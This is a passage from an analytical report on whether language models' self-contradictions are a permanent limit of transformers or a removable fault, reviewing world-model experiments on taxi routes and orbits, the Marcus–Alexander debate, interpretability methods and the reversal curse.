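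Still, the missing term doesn't prove that contradictions must persist. A model can only reject its own example if the example or the verdict is wrong, so

$$\Pr(\text{contradiction}) \le \Pr(\text{bad example}) + \Pr(\text{bad verdict}).$$

If training keeps reducing both kinds of error, contradictions have to become rare too, even though training doesn't directly reward agreement. The missing term explains why today's contradiction rate $r$ can be high, but it sets no lower bound on $m$, the lowest rate that training could reach. To establish such a bound, a critic needs a reason why the errors can't keep falling.

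Marcus's reason is that the training data never cover everything, and the error rate on questions far from the data doesn't fall. His even-number experiment clearly shows such a floor, but the floor's cause was specific to the networks of 1998. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, and attention can copy a token from one place to another, so what it learns about copying one digit can carry over to the next. Whether a subtler version of the problem remains in transformers is an empirical question.

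### Explaining a procedure without carrying it out

Zhang, who wrote the paper as a personal project while working at Amazon Web Services, gives the most explicit account of how a model might state a rule correctly but fail to apply it. In his opening example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and calculated that 9.11 minus 9.9 is 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals, it explained the procedure correctly and used it on the same two numbers to get the right answer. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and makes three claims about its causes.

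The first is that a model's starting representation of a token is an average over all the contexts in which the token appears. Zhang gave LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023, the prompt "9.11 is a", and it continued with words such as "day" and "tragedy". After "9.9 is a", it continued with "number" and "decimal". A calculator would treat both strings as numbers, but the model has no step that reliably removes associations such as the one between "9.11" and the attack of 11 September 2001.

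Zhang's second claim is that a transformer can't do exact arithmetic in a single pass and therefore has to memorise patterns. This would be a fundamental limit, but the argument has serious gaps. Zhang points out that a network built from straight-line pieces can't compute $x \times y$ exactly. For numbers of limited size, though, a close enough approximation is sufficient to pick the right answer from a list of whole numbers. He also relies on a theorem that transformers of fixed depth can only compute functions in a class called TC⁰ (roughly, what circuits with a fixed number of layers of majority votes can compute), and says that multiplication lies outside this class. But multiplying two whole numbers is a textbook example of a function inside it. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent models from learning to multiply, although this doesn't show that they do.

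The third claim bears most directly on self-contradiction. Zhang argues that next-token prediction treats "how to multiply" and "what is 23 × 17" as unrelated pieces of text to complete, so the model stores them separately and the explanation never guides the calculation. To test this, he built 250 arithmetic problems, 50 for each of five operations, and wrote each in three forms:

- an instruction, such as "To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts...";
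- an equation, such as "56 × 76 = 4256";
- a sentence that gives the result in words, such as one about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days.

He fed these to LLaMA2-7B-chat, recorded the list of numbers the model used to represent each text, and measured the distances between the groups' averages. The instructions and the equations formed separate clusters, and the worded results lay closer to the equations than to the instructions.

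This result is compatible with Zhang's theory, but almost any theory would predict it. Instructions and equations differ in length, vocabulary and grammar, and a model that represented them identically could hardly predict what comes next in each. To establish a dissociation, Zhang would have to show that the part of the network that encodes the explanation doesn't influence the calculation, for example by altering that part and checking whether the calculation changes. He didn't run such a test. He acknowledges that t-SNE, the method he used to draw the clusters, may miss relevant structure, and that his conclusions may not apply to other architectures or training methods.

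Another of his experiments has a similar weakness. He tracked the model's internal state through its layers as it solved 20 sums and products, and found that the state gradually approached its final form. He takes this as evidence that the model was fitting patterns instead of calculating, but a network that ran an algorithm a few steps per layer could show the same gradual approach.

### A street map that doesn't fit together

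The world-model studies measure consistency in settings where the researchers know the truth. Two of the researchers, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan, also worked on the Potemkin paper. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "N NW NE E". The models never saw a map. The team generated three kinds of route from the real network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and random walks.

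The models did very well by the usual standards. Nearly 100 percent of their predicted turns were legal, and 97 percent of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. But making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four played on a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will nearly always make a legal move, because columns are rarely full.

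The team therefore tested whether the model treats two routes to the same place as equivalent. If two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner by different streets, the same onward routes are open to both. The compression score is the share of such cases in which the model treats the two routes as equivalent, and a true map would score 1. The model trained on shortest paths scored 0.10, the one trained on altered maps 0.05, and the one trained on random walks 0.50. This is close to self-contradiction in this report's sense, since the model gives different answers about the same corner depending on the route taken to it.

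Vafa and colleagues' score is strict because a pair of routes fails if the model rejects even one of the onward journeys tested. With 30 journeys per pair, a model that wrongly rejected a little over 2 percent of them, independently, would score about 0.5. The random-walk model could therefore be much more consistent than its score suggests, but we can't confidently say the same of a model that scores 0.05.

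Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that each model's routes implied. The maps contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers above other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the random-walk model's error rate, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They then forced the models to take unhelpful detours. When detours replaced 1 percent of turns, the shortest-path model's share of valid journeys fell from 99 to 66 percent, and at 10 percent of turns it fell to 6 percent. The random-walk model held up better, and still completed 51 percent of journeys when detours replaced three quarters of the turns.

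Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and found an accurate map, even though it seems natural to conclude that these models have incoherent ones. They could read off the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. When they changed the position the model had encoded, it usually chose the right move for the new position, so the model was using the map.

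The errors arose because the model sometimes confused one intersection with another. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the current one is weak, the pattern for another can become stronger. The model then proposes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. This mostly happened late in long journeys when the destination was still far away, a situation that was very rare in training. The control with random errors couldn't detect this because it spread the errors evenly instead of concentrating them where the model confuses intersections.

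Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, the model had correctly encoded both routes as ending at the same intersection, yet in 94 of them it gave inconsistent answers about what could follow. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This helped but was far from fixing the problem, so an accurate map is not enough for reliable behaviour.

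The other two models fit the original diagnosis better. In the shortest-path model, 12.7 percent of intersections passed the same 90 percent threshold, and in the model trained on altered maps, 17.1 percent did. All three are transformers trained on next-token prediction, so the large difference between them can't come from the architecture or the objective alone. Beckmann and colleagues think the training routes matter most, since random walks include routes through the city that shortest paths never take.

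Changing the training objective also had some effect. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token, which is closer to the additional term that critics say is missing. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, this objective raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.56, though the model encoded streets more accurately. Teoh and colleagues also found that models with more layers did substantially better on the taxi task, while wider models hardly improved.

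### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts well has learned something it can use for other tasks. Kepler could predict the orbits of planets from geometric patterns, but Newton's law of gravitation also explained other things. The team trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

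They then gave the model further training on a small number of examples in which the answer was the gravitational force on a planet. A model that had worked out Newtonian mechanics should need very little help with this, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find out which law the predictions followed. Newton's law says that

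$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't even contain the distance. When the team ran the same procedure on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

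Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it used different laws for different samples. Its poor force predictions support the claim that it hadn't learned Newton's law in a usable form, but the five formulas are weaker evidence that it used five separate laws. All five came from one model after one round of further training, each fitted to a different random selection of 1,000 of its predictions. If the predictions are just bad, a program that searches for formulas will probably find a different one each time. The comparison with the simple method shows only that the program works on accurate predictions.

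Experiments with the board game Othello show that a network can score poorly on such tests and still learn useful things about the board from predicting moves. The team trained several kinds of network to predict moves, then tested whether they treated two sequences of moves alike when both led to the same board. They often didn't, and tended to group together different boards that allow the same legal moves. Yet after a little more training, the transformer could identify which player had more pieces with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for an otherwise identical network that had never been trained on Othello moves.

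The same experiments are evidence against blaming the transformer in particular. All five designs had the weakness on Othello, although the transformer did worse than the other four on the simpler task of keeping track of a position on a short line.

### From small models to language models

The taxi and orbit models are tiny by current standards, and each learned from a single kind of data. This makes the experiments clean, because the researchers knew the true map and the true law and controlled all the training data. It also limits what the results imply about a model trained on physics textbooks and street directories. Training on coordinates alone gives a network no reason to favour force over any other quantity that can be calculated from an orbit.

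Both teams included small tests of commercial language models. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about seating three people in three seats. When two different sets of clues leave the same seating arrangements possible, a consistent solver should accept the same further clues after either set. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was only 0.21. According to the paper's text, no model scored above 0.40, although its table lists 0.53 for one version of Qwen 1.5. Either way, all eight models, which date from 2024 or earlier, fell well short of a perfect score of 1.

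In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's coordinates at 450 points in time, along with 10 of the corresponding force values, and asked for the rest. The predictions were mostly poor. The prompt didn't mention force, so the models had to notice that the values fall with the square of the distance. In the sample prompt, the value multiplied by the squared distance stays close to 0.021, which a careful physicist would probably spot. But the study only tested whether models recognise a law unprompted, on five solar systems, and not whether they apply it consistently once someone names it.

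The case for a fundamental limit therefore combines two kinds of argument. The first concerns mechanism: the missing agreement term and the lack of explicit variables. It doesn't depend on any particular failure. The second generalizes from the taxi-route, orbit and potemkin failures to all future transformers. This generalization would be strong if the same failures had survived many changes of scale and training, but it is weaker when one change in the training routes turns a model without a usable map into one with an accurate map.

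Marcus uses both kinds of argument. His remark to Hoffmann that companies had added more data without solving the core problems is an inductive argument about the models of 2024. The essay *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* presents him as inferring from models' ridiculous mistakes that they lack the skill of world-modelling. On this reading, a model that answered every question correctly would still be something like a giant lookup table. The essay objects that people may not have clean world models either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. This reconstruction comes from a critic and may be unfair to Marcus, but no improvement in a model's answers could count against the view it describes.

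### What the critics would build, and what might persuade them

Marcus wants to combine neural networks with classical AI, in which programmers write explicit symbols and rules. He likens the two to the fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He classes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as neurosymbolic and cites it as a successful hybrid. He doesn't claim that combining the two will be enough, since a system would also have to build structured representations from what it observes. In Communications of the ACM, he is also open to other forms of deep learning, especially those that "play nicer with symbols".

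Even a system that used a single explicit rule for a concept such as the sunk cost fallacy might contradict itself. Some neural component would still have to turn a person's story into symbols, and it might do so differently on two occasions.

Zhang also favours hybrid designs, and says they would need a way to monitor their own reasoning and decide when to rely on a rule. Vafa and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data by building his laws of motion into a neural network. This shows that building in the right structure helps, but it required knowing much of the physics beforehand.

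The critics say less about what would change their minds. Marcus told Hoffmann that he would be "genuinely impressed" by a system that passed the comprehension challenge he proposed in 2014. It would have to watch a new film that isn't in its training data and explain why the characters acted as they did or why a line was funny, as reliably as an average viewer. This would be a demanding test of whether a system can keep track of a changing situation. But he didn't say that a pass would refute his view of language models, and a system that passed might contain symbolic parts that he would credit for the success.

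Zhang's predictions are more specific. He expects the separation between instructions and calculations to persist in every family of models, including reasoning models, and models to handle variations on familiar formats but consistently fail on new ones. The first prediction is too easy to satisfy, for the reasons given above. The second is a fair test. If a language model without tools could learn a procedure from a description and apply it reliably to notation it had never seen, that would be strong evidence against Zhang's account of why models contradict themselves.

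## The case that self-contradiction is a removable fault

The Potemkin experiments tested nine models released in 2024 and 2025. To conclude that no transformer could do better, a critic needs a reason that also applies to transformers nobody has built yet. Defenders of language models say the critics haven't given one. In the Potemkin paper, models with the same broad architecture contradicted themselves on between 1.5 and 32 percent of their examples, so the architecture alone can't determine the rate. Defenders also point out that later models got many of the critics' best-known examples right.

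### What a failure is evidence of

Marcus doesn't claim to have proved that language models are a dead end. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), he calls their failures "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should consider alternatives, and puts the probability that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90 percent. How strong is this evidence? If $L$ is a permanent limit and $E$ an observed failure, Bayes' rule gives

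$$\frac{P(L \mid E)}{P(\neg L \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid L)}{P(E \mid \neg L)} \times \frac{P(L)}{P(\neg L)}.$$

A failure is strong evidence of a limit on language models only if it would be surprising without that limit. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, couldn't add one trophy to two. Hardly anyone thought such a small model was close to general intelligence, so people on both sides of the debate should have expected failures like this. Seeing them should barely have changed anyone's view of whether language models can lead to AGI.

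The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument in 2022, when he and Marcus debated the question on their blogs. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, but called the figure irresponsible because nobody knows how to make the comparison. If it is even roughly right, GPT-3 was a thousand times smaller than a brain, and its mistakes are weak evidence of what a brain-sized network would do.

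Alexander then imagined a test of every reasoning problem one might put to a person, on which GPT-2 scored 20 percent and GPT-3 scored 40. He asked why some later GPT shouldn't score 100. It might, but two scores aren't enough to tell. If each gain were half the size of the one before, the scores would run 20, 40, 50, 55 and so on, and never pass 60. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says that nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so just short of human level. This is a good reply to the claim that AGI is impossible, but it doesn't support the claim that scaling will certainly produce AGI, which also requires an argument about where progress levels off.

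### The record of Marcus's lists

In January 2020, Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had completed absurdly. For example, it completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". That August, he and his frequent co-author Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*. One prompt described a thirsty person with a cold who accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

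Alexander tried some of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet* (2022). Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the newer model got five clearly right and two arguably right. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, it got four right, and Alexander gave it half a point for a fifth, about a lawyer whose suit is stained but who owns a stylish bathing suit. The new model's answer still had him wear the bathing suit to court, but included an acknowledgement that this would normally be inappropriate. Alexander also tried conceptually similar prompts to check whether OpenAI had just added Marcus's examples by hand, and concluded that it hadn't.

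Alexander blamed some of the remaining failures on the prompts. The newer model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", an answer Marcus had counted as wrong when GPT-2 gave it. But Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English, so someone from New Jersey who mentions being fluent in a language may well mean Spanish. When Alexander instead began a sentence about the first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model completed it with "English".

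This is a fair defence of the Trenton answer. It works less well for a prompt about keys left in a pub, where Alexander needed two rewordings before the model said the keys were still there. The successful rewording shows that the model could work out the answer, but also that the answer depended on the phrasing, which is the kind of inconsistency critics complain about.

Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that some examples had been fixed but the general problems hadn't. He also said that new models might have been trained on his published examples, which outsiders couldn't check because OpenAI kept its training data secret. When Davis reran the full set of questions from the *Technology Review* article, he found fewer absurd answers and some new correct ones, but the newer model did worse on some questions. The overall improvement was much smaller than on Alexander's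 six prompts.

Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could find improvements but no deterioration. Random variation makes this bias worse. Suppose a model answers each of a set of hard questions correctly half the time. If someone reruns the questions it got wrong on the same model, about half will come out right, even though the model has not improved.

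The bet in Alexander's title was with a reader named Vitor, not with Marcus, and was about image generators. Vitor thought OpenAI's DALL-E mixed up the elements of complicated scenes because it had no model of the world, and that fixing this would require something close to full artificial intelligence. Alexander expected larger models to fix it within three years. An index page titled *Gary Marcus* lists two later posts in which Alexander claimed victory, *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* and *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The second title suggests that the first claim was premature.

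In a 2026 letter to Pinker, Alexander writes that GPT-4 could add two and one, GPT-5 could do harder problems, and an internal OpenAI model recently solved Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker had doubted in 2022 that each larger model would avoid its predecessor's blunders. He had also written that even if they all did, this wouldn't show that they were approaching AGI, a concept he considers meaningless.

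Nearly all of this evidence concerns errors rather than contradictions. None of the 15 prompts in *My Bet* requires a model to judge its own answer. Falling error rates still matter, because they limit how often a model can contradict itself. But a model can solve very hard problems and still be inconsistent on easier ones. The 2026 models that Beger and colleagues tested on grid puzzles could often write a correct program for a rule and then break that rule in another task.

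### Patching or general improvement

When Marcus says the general problems remain, he could mean that people can still find failures of the same kinds, or that such failures are as common as ever. The first claim is much easier to defend. Marcus and Davis ran roughly 150 prompts on GPT-3. The same number of prompts would produce about 15 failures in a model that failed 10 percent of the time. If the model failed only 1 percent of the time, they would still have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one failure.

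Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Their success would have shown that GPT-4 was imperfect, which neither man doubted, but not whether the underlying ability had improved. Failures per attempt are a much better measure of that, and Marcus allowed that they might find fewer "absolute howlers per attempt" than with GPT-3.

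To distinguish patching from general improvement, researchers could compare two failure rates across generations of models, one on published examples and one on new problems of the same kind. Both rates will fall if the models are improving generally, but the second will stay about the same if developers are only patching the published examples. The researchers would have to write the new problems after the models finished training, include questions that earlier models got right, and ask each question several times. They would also have to choose the kinds of problem in advance, so that critics couldn't move to harder questions after every success and defenders couldn't drop the ones that models still fail.

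Alexander's similar prompts were a small, informal version of this test, and the results suggested that the models had improved generally. The grid puzzles give Marcus some support, because the models did far worse on newly written puzzles than on public ones. The new puzzles may have been harder, so the gap doesn't show how much having seen the public puzzles helped the models. But it does show why success on a published list is weak evidence about a whole class of problems.

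Alexander acknowledges that even a fall in faults on new problems wouldn't prove that every fault is fixable. He gives the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matched a user's words to scripted replies. If someone said "Hello" an hour into a conversation, ELIZA would greet them again. A programmer could have fixed this, and perhaps many similar faults, without bringing ELIZA any closer to human intelligence. Alexander concludes that Marcus may be right about a missing ingredient, but that Marcus's examples don't reveal it, since each disappears within a year or two.

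### World models by degrees

Alexander's deeper disagreement with Marcus is about what common sense is. He thinks people have layers of pattern-matching rather than a clean world model, and that the deepest layers approximate logic when a person is old enough, educated enough and paying attention.

Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, against 63 percent for GPT-3. These percentages match 11 and 9.5 out of the 15 prompts in *My Bet*, so the child probably beat GPT-3 by one and a half answers. A single child can't establish much about human development, but she illustrates his point that a mind can fail such questions without lacking a component, since five-year-olds don't need a new brain part to become adults who can answer them.

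Alexander also cites the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who told Uzbek peasants that all bears are white where there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there were. One man replied that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen. Alexander takes such answers as evidence that people acquire abstract reasoning from their culture, but they are poor evidence that people are incoherent. The man added that he would believe an old man who had seen a white bear there, so he seems to have been applying a consistent rule about whom to trust.

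If world-modelling comes in degrees, a single absurd answer can't show that a model has none of it. But that wouldn't show that transformers can reach every degree. Alexander was "close to 50-50" on whether a large enough network would develop human-like world-modelling without some special structure. Marcus replied that human weaknesses are the wrong standard for AGI.

### Three versions of the rebuttal

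People who think self-contradiction is removable disagree about what would remove it. The boldest position is that scaling up data, parameters and computation would be enough. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that neural networks generalise better and show new abilities as all three increase.

Supporters explain this by saying that a few thousand memorised sums take up less of a network's capacity than a rule for addition, but that the rule takes up less once there are enough sums. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues observed a switch of this kind in a tiny transformer trained on addition that wraps round to zero at 113. It first memorised its training examples, then much later began to answer new sums almost perfectly, using a method that amounts to adding angles on a circle.

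The same pressure could lead a language model to use one concept of rhyme for both writing and judging, because one shared concept takes up less capacity than two separate habits. But slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy may not have a short, exact rule as addition does, so a network might predict text about them quite well with a collection of habits that sometimes conflict.

Marcus has said he would accept that scaling is enough if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could pass a version of his film comprehension challenge extended to novels. He promised to post a video admitting that he was wrong if that happened. The condition excludes models that pass by any method other than scaling, and many defenders now rely on such methods.

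People who think the fault is removable argue that new training methods can fix it without a new architecture. Developers could reward a model for agreeing with itself, or for answers that a program has checked. Arguments that rest on next-token prediction, such as the one that its training objective has no term for agreement, don't apply to a model that also receives this kind of training. The taxi models partly support this position, since a transformer trained on random walks learned an accurate map of Manhattan while one trained on shortest paths didn't. The danger is that rewarding self-agreement could reinforce a model's mistakes, making it more consistent but no more reliable.

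A more cautious position is that a language model suffices as one part of a larger system in which other programs store facts and check answers. Its supporters can accept that no pure language model will become AGI. Marcus can accept much of this position too, because he counts it as a paradigm shift to use a language model as only one component, alongside a memory for symbolic statements. He wrote that if the first AGI were half language model and half symbolic system, both camps could claim it as a descendant. Such a system would prove Marcus right about the need for symbols, but it would also refute the claim that nobody can build AGI on a language model.

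The forecasts that Alexander and Marcus exchanged in 2022 show how much they agreed on. Alexander gave a 90 percent chance that AGI would descend from the kind of deep learning that produced GPT-3, a 66 percent chance that it would do so without a shift towards deliberately added neurosymbolic parts, and only a 40 percent chance that it would need no further paradigm shift at all. He therefore thought a paradigm shift was 60 percent likely, while Marcus thought it was 90 percent likely. They differed more about symbols, which Marcus thought were 80 percent likely to be necessary. Marcus put Alexander's figure at 34 percent, which is slightly too high because it includes the chance that AGI won't descend from deep learning at all. Marcus accepted the 66 and 40 percent forecasts as bets.

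In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander argues that AGI could arrive soon even if language models never get there. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted $T$ years will last at least $t$ more with probability

$$\frac{T}{T+t}.$$

The chance of a replacement reaches 25 percent when $t = T/3$. The transformer appeared nine years ago, in 2017, so this rule gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same calculation gives about five years. He expects AI companies to search hard for a new paradigm once scaling stops working, and then to scale it up quickly with the computing power they already have.

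Some researchers who reject language models as a route to AGI still worry about what might replace them. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects superintelligence to come from a different, brain-like kind of AI. But Lindy's Law doesn't depend on what an advance does, so Alexander's 25 percent chance of an advance within three years covers any advance of the right size. If only half of such advances would cure self-contradiction, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and cures it is about one in eight.

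## Whether a model holds one representation of a concept or several

The second premise of the argument from self-contradiction is that contradictory answers, such as GPT-4o's about "soft" and "out" in the poem, come from conflicting representations inside the model. The answers alone can't establish this, but researchers can also study a network's internal activity. They have found that models hold some knowledge in disconnected pieces and reuse some concepts across many tasks.

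### Probes, features and interventions

Each layer of a transformer produces a long list of numbers, $h$, for every token. The simplest way to look for a concept in $h$ is a linear probe. To test whether a model encodes rhyme, a researcher would show it thousands of word pairs, record $h$ for each pair, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for pairs that rhyme and negative for the rest. If the formula also sorts new pairs correctly, $h$ contains information about rhyme that a linear formula can extract.

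A model may not use the information that a probe can recover from its activity. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives the example of a transformer trained on Othello moves. A probe can recover the position of the pieces from the transformer's activity. To show that the transformer relies on this encoded board, researchers have to alter the encoding and check whether the predicted moves change to fit the new position.

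A probe can also miss information that a model holds. The Othello network seems to encode squares as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. Because the players alternate, "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe for black pieces could fail on a network that tracks the board perfectly.

With probes, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse features avoid this. A single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things, probably because networks encode more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activity as a sum

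$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are fixed directions, called features, and nearly all the strengths $a_i$ are zero on any given text. They name a feature by reading the passages that activate it. The sum is only approximate, the names are human judgements, and one concept may show up as several features, so the number of features about rhyme isn't the number of concepts of rhyme.

In an intervention, researchers change $h$ partway through the network, let the remaining layers run, and compare the outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

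This is much better evidence than a probe could give that the model works out the state as a step towards finding the capital. It doesn't rule out other routes, and the team found a memorised shortcut operating alongside the two-step one. Interventions also often need unnaturally strong changes to $h$, and one may fail only because the researchers changed the wrong thing.

### Facts stored in one direction

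The best-known evidence of disconnected knowledge is the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on sentences like "X is the composer of Y", where Y is an invented piece, couldn't answer "Who composed Y?" In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) explain this as a failure of binding, or tying separate pieces of information to one entity. A person who reads one day that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics and another day that it was the centre of the French Revolution will attach both facts to the same city. Wang and Sun think transformers often fail to make such connections.

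The researchers first tested whether a transformer can learn reversal at all. They invented entities and six pairs of inverse relations, like "wife of" and "husband of". The training data contained every fact in both directions for one group of entities but in only one direction for another, and the network had to supply the missing direction. Each entity was represented by its own list of numbers instead of a name, so the network never had to recognise an entity from its name.

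Standard transformers did well on this. Wang and Sun scored them by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct entity's position in the network's ranking, so a perfect score is 1. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98 and mostly rose with the number of entities.

Then they gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and ten entities shared each token. The networks trained to predict names in the usual way got none of the reversed facts right, regardless of depth.

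Wang and Sun blame two faults, which they call inconsistency and entanglement. Inconsistency arises because the network represents an entity in different layers depending on its role. When "Tom Smith" is the subject of a sentence, the lower layers combine the two tokens into a representation of the person. When "Tom Smith" is the answer, the upper layers build a representation used to produce the name. Ordinary training doesn't force the two representations to match. From "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", the network learns to go from Tom as subject to Mary as answer. A question about Mary's husband starts from Mary as subject, and training on this sentence doesn't link that representation to Tom.

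Entanglement means that learning about one entity disturbs another. Suppose the layer that forms the representations of two people, $a$ and $b$, computes them from the same columns of weights $v_i$, as $a = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ and $b = \sum_i \beta_i v_i$. The activations $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ depend on the two names. A training step of size $\eta$ on the loss $L$ changes the shared columns, and so changes $a$ by

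$$\Delta a = -\eta \, \lVert \alpha \rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \; - \; \eta \, (\alpha \cdot \beta) \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

The first term is the correction meant for $a$. The second is a share of the correction meant for $b$, and it grows with the overlap between the two names' activations. If $\lVert \alpha \rVert^2 = 1$ and $\alpha \cdot \beta = 0.3$, Tom Smith's representation also receives 30 percent of the correction meant for Ann Smith. The derivation covers only one layer, but Wang and Sun expect the distortions to accumulate in deeper networks.

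They tested the explanation by redesigning the network to remove each fault. To remove inconsistency, they used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design proposed by AI researcher Yann LeCun. The network predicts the representation that its lower layers produce from the input "Mary Stone", rather than the tokens of the name. Training rewards a prediction for being closer to that representation than to those of other entities in the same batch, so the network has to represent Mary similarly whether she is the answer or the subject.

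This network could reverse facts, but it did worse as Wang and Sun added layers or made more entities share each name token. With 20 entities per token, the deeper versions' performance could drop almost to zero, as the account of entanglement predicts. Making the network wider helped only a little. A memory layer, which is extremely wide but activates only a few units at a time, helped much more, with almost the same number of parameters as the wider layers it replaced (61.4 million against 61.1 million). Adding a memory layer to an ordinary transformer did not help, which suggests that inconsistency is the more basic fault.

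Wang and Sun also applied the design to arithmetic. A network that stores "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z" in its weights has to work out 8 and then attach it to Z, which takes a reversal. Their network beat OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems with up to about 6,500 such facts. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because they built their network for this kind of problem, while the commercial models had to find the relevant facts in a long, shuffled prompt.

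These experiments provide stronger evidence than most about representations because removing the suspected cause also removed the failure. But the networks were small and the data synthetic, and nobody compared Mary as subject with Mary as answer inside a commercial model. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their designs depended on knowing where in the network the concepts would form, and that the memory layer assumes one name per concept. The layer would hinder learning wherever two names mean the same thing.

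The reversal curse is a gap in a model's knowledge, not a contradiction. A model that can name Tom's wife but can't say who Mary's husband is would contradict itself only if it named someone other than Tom. The curse shows that a model can store one fact in unconnected pieces, which makes conflict possible, but it doesn't show that the pieces disagree. It isn't simply a fault of the transformer architecture, which learned reversal once Wang and Sun gave it concepts instead of names.

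### The evolved skull and the trained skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues propose that such fragmentation is widespread. Under their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, networks trained towards a fixed objective tend to split a single concept into disconnected pieces that they use in different contexts. These pieces also become mixed up with pieces of unrelated concepts, so changing one disturbs the others. The researchers compare this to spaghetti code, in which a programmer has pasted slightly different copies of the same function throughout a program.

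The evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs its colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture and see how the image takes shape layer by layer.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time, with no target in mind. Over many generations, they arrived at a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to reproduce that skull by gradient descent, the standard method, and the two pictures look identical.

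The two networks look very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the patterns are irregular and become symmetrical only at the output. When the researchers varied single weights in the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, varying any single weight distorted the picture without changing it in a meaningful way. The difference remained when they changed weights in random combinations, so it doesn't depend on varying one weight at a time.

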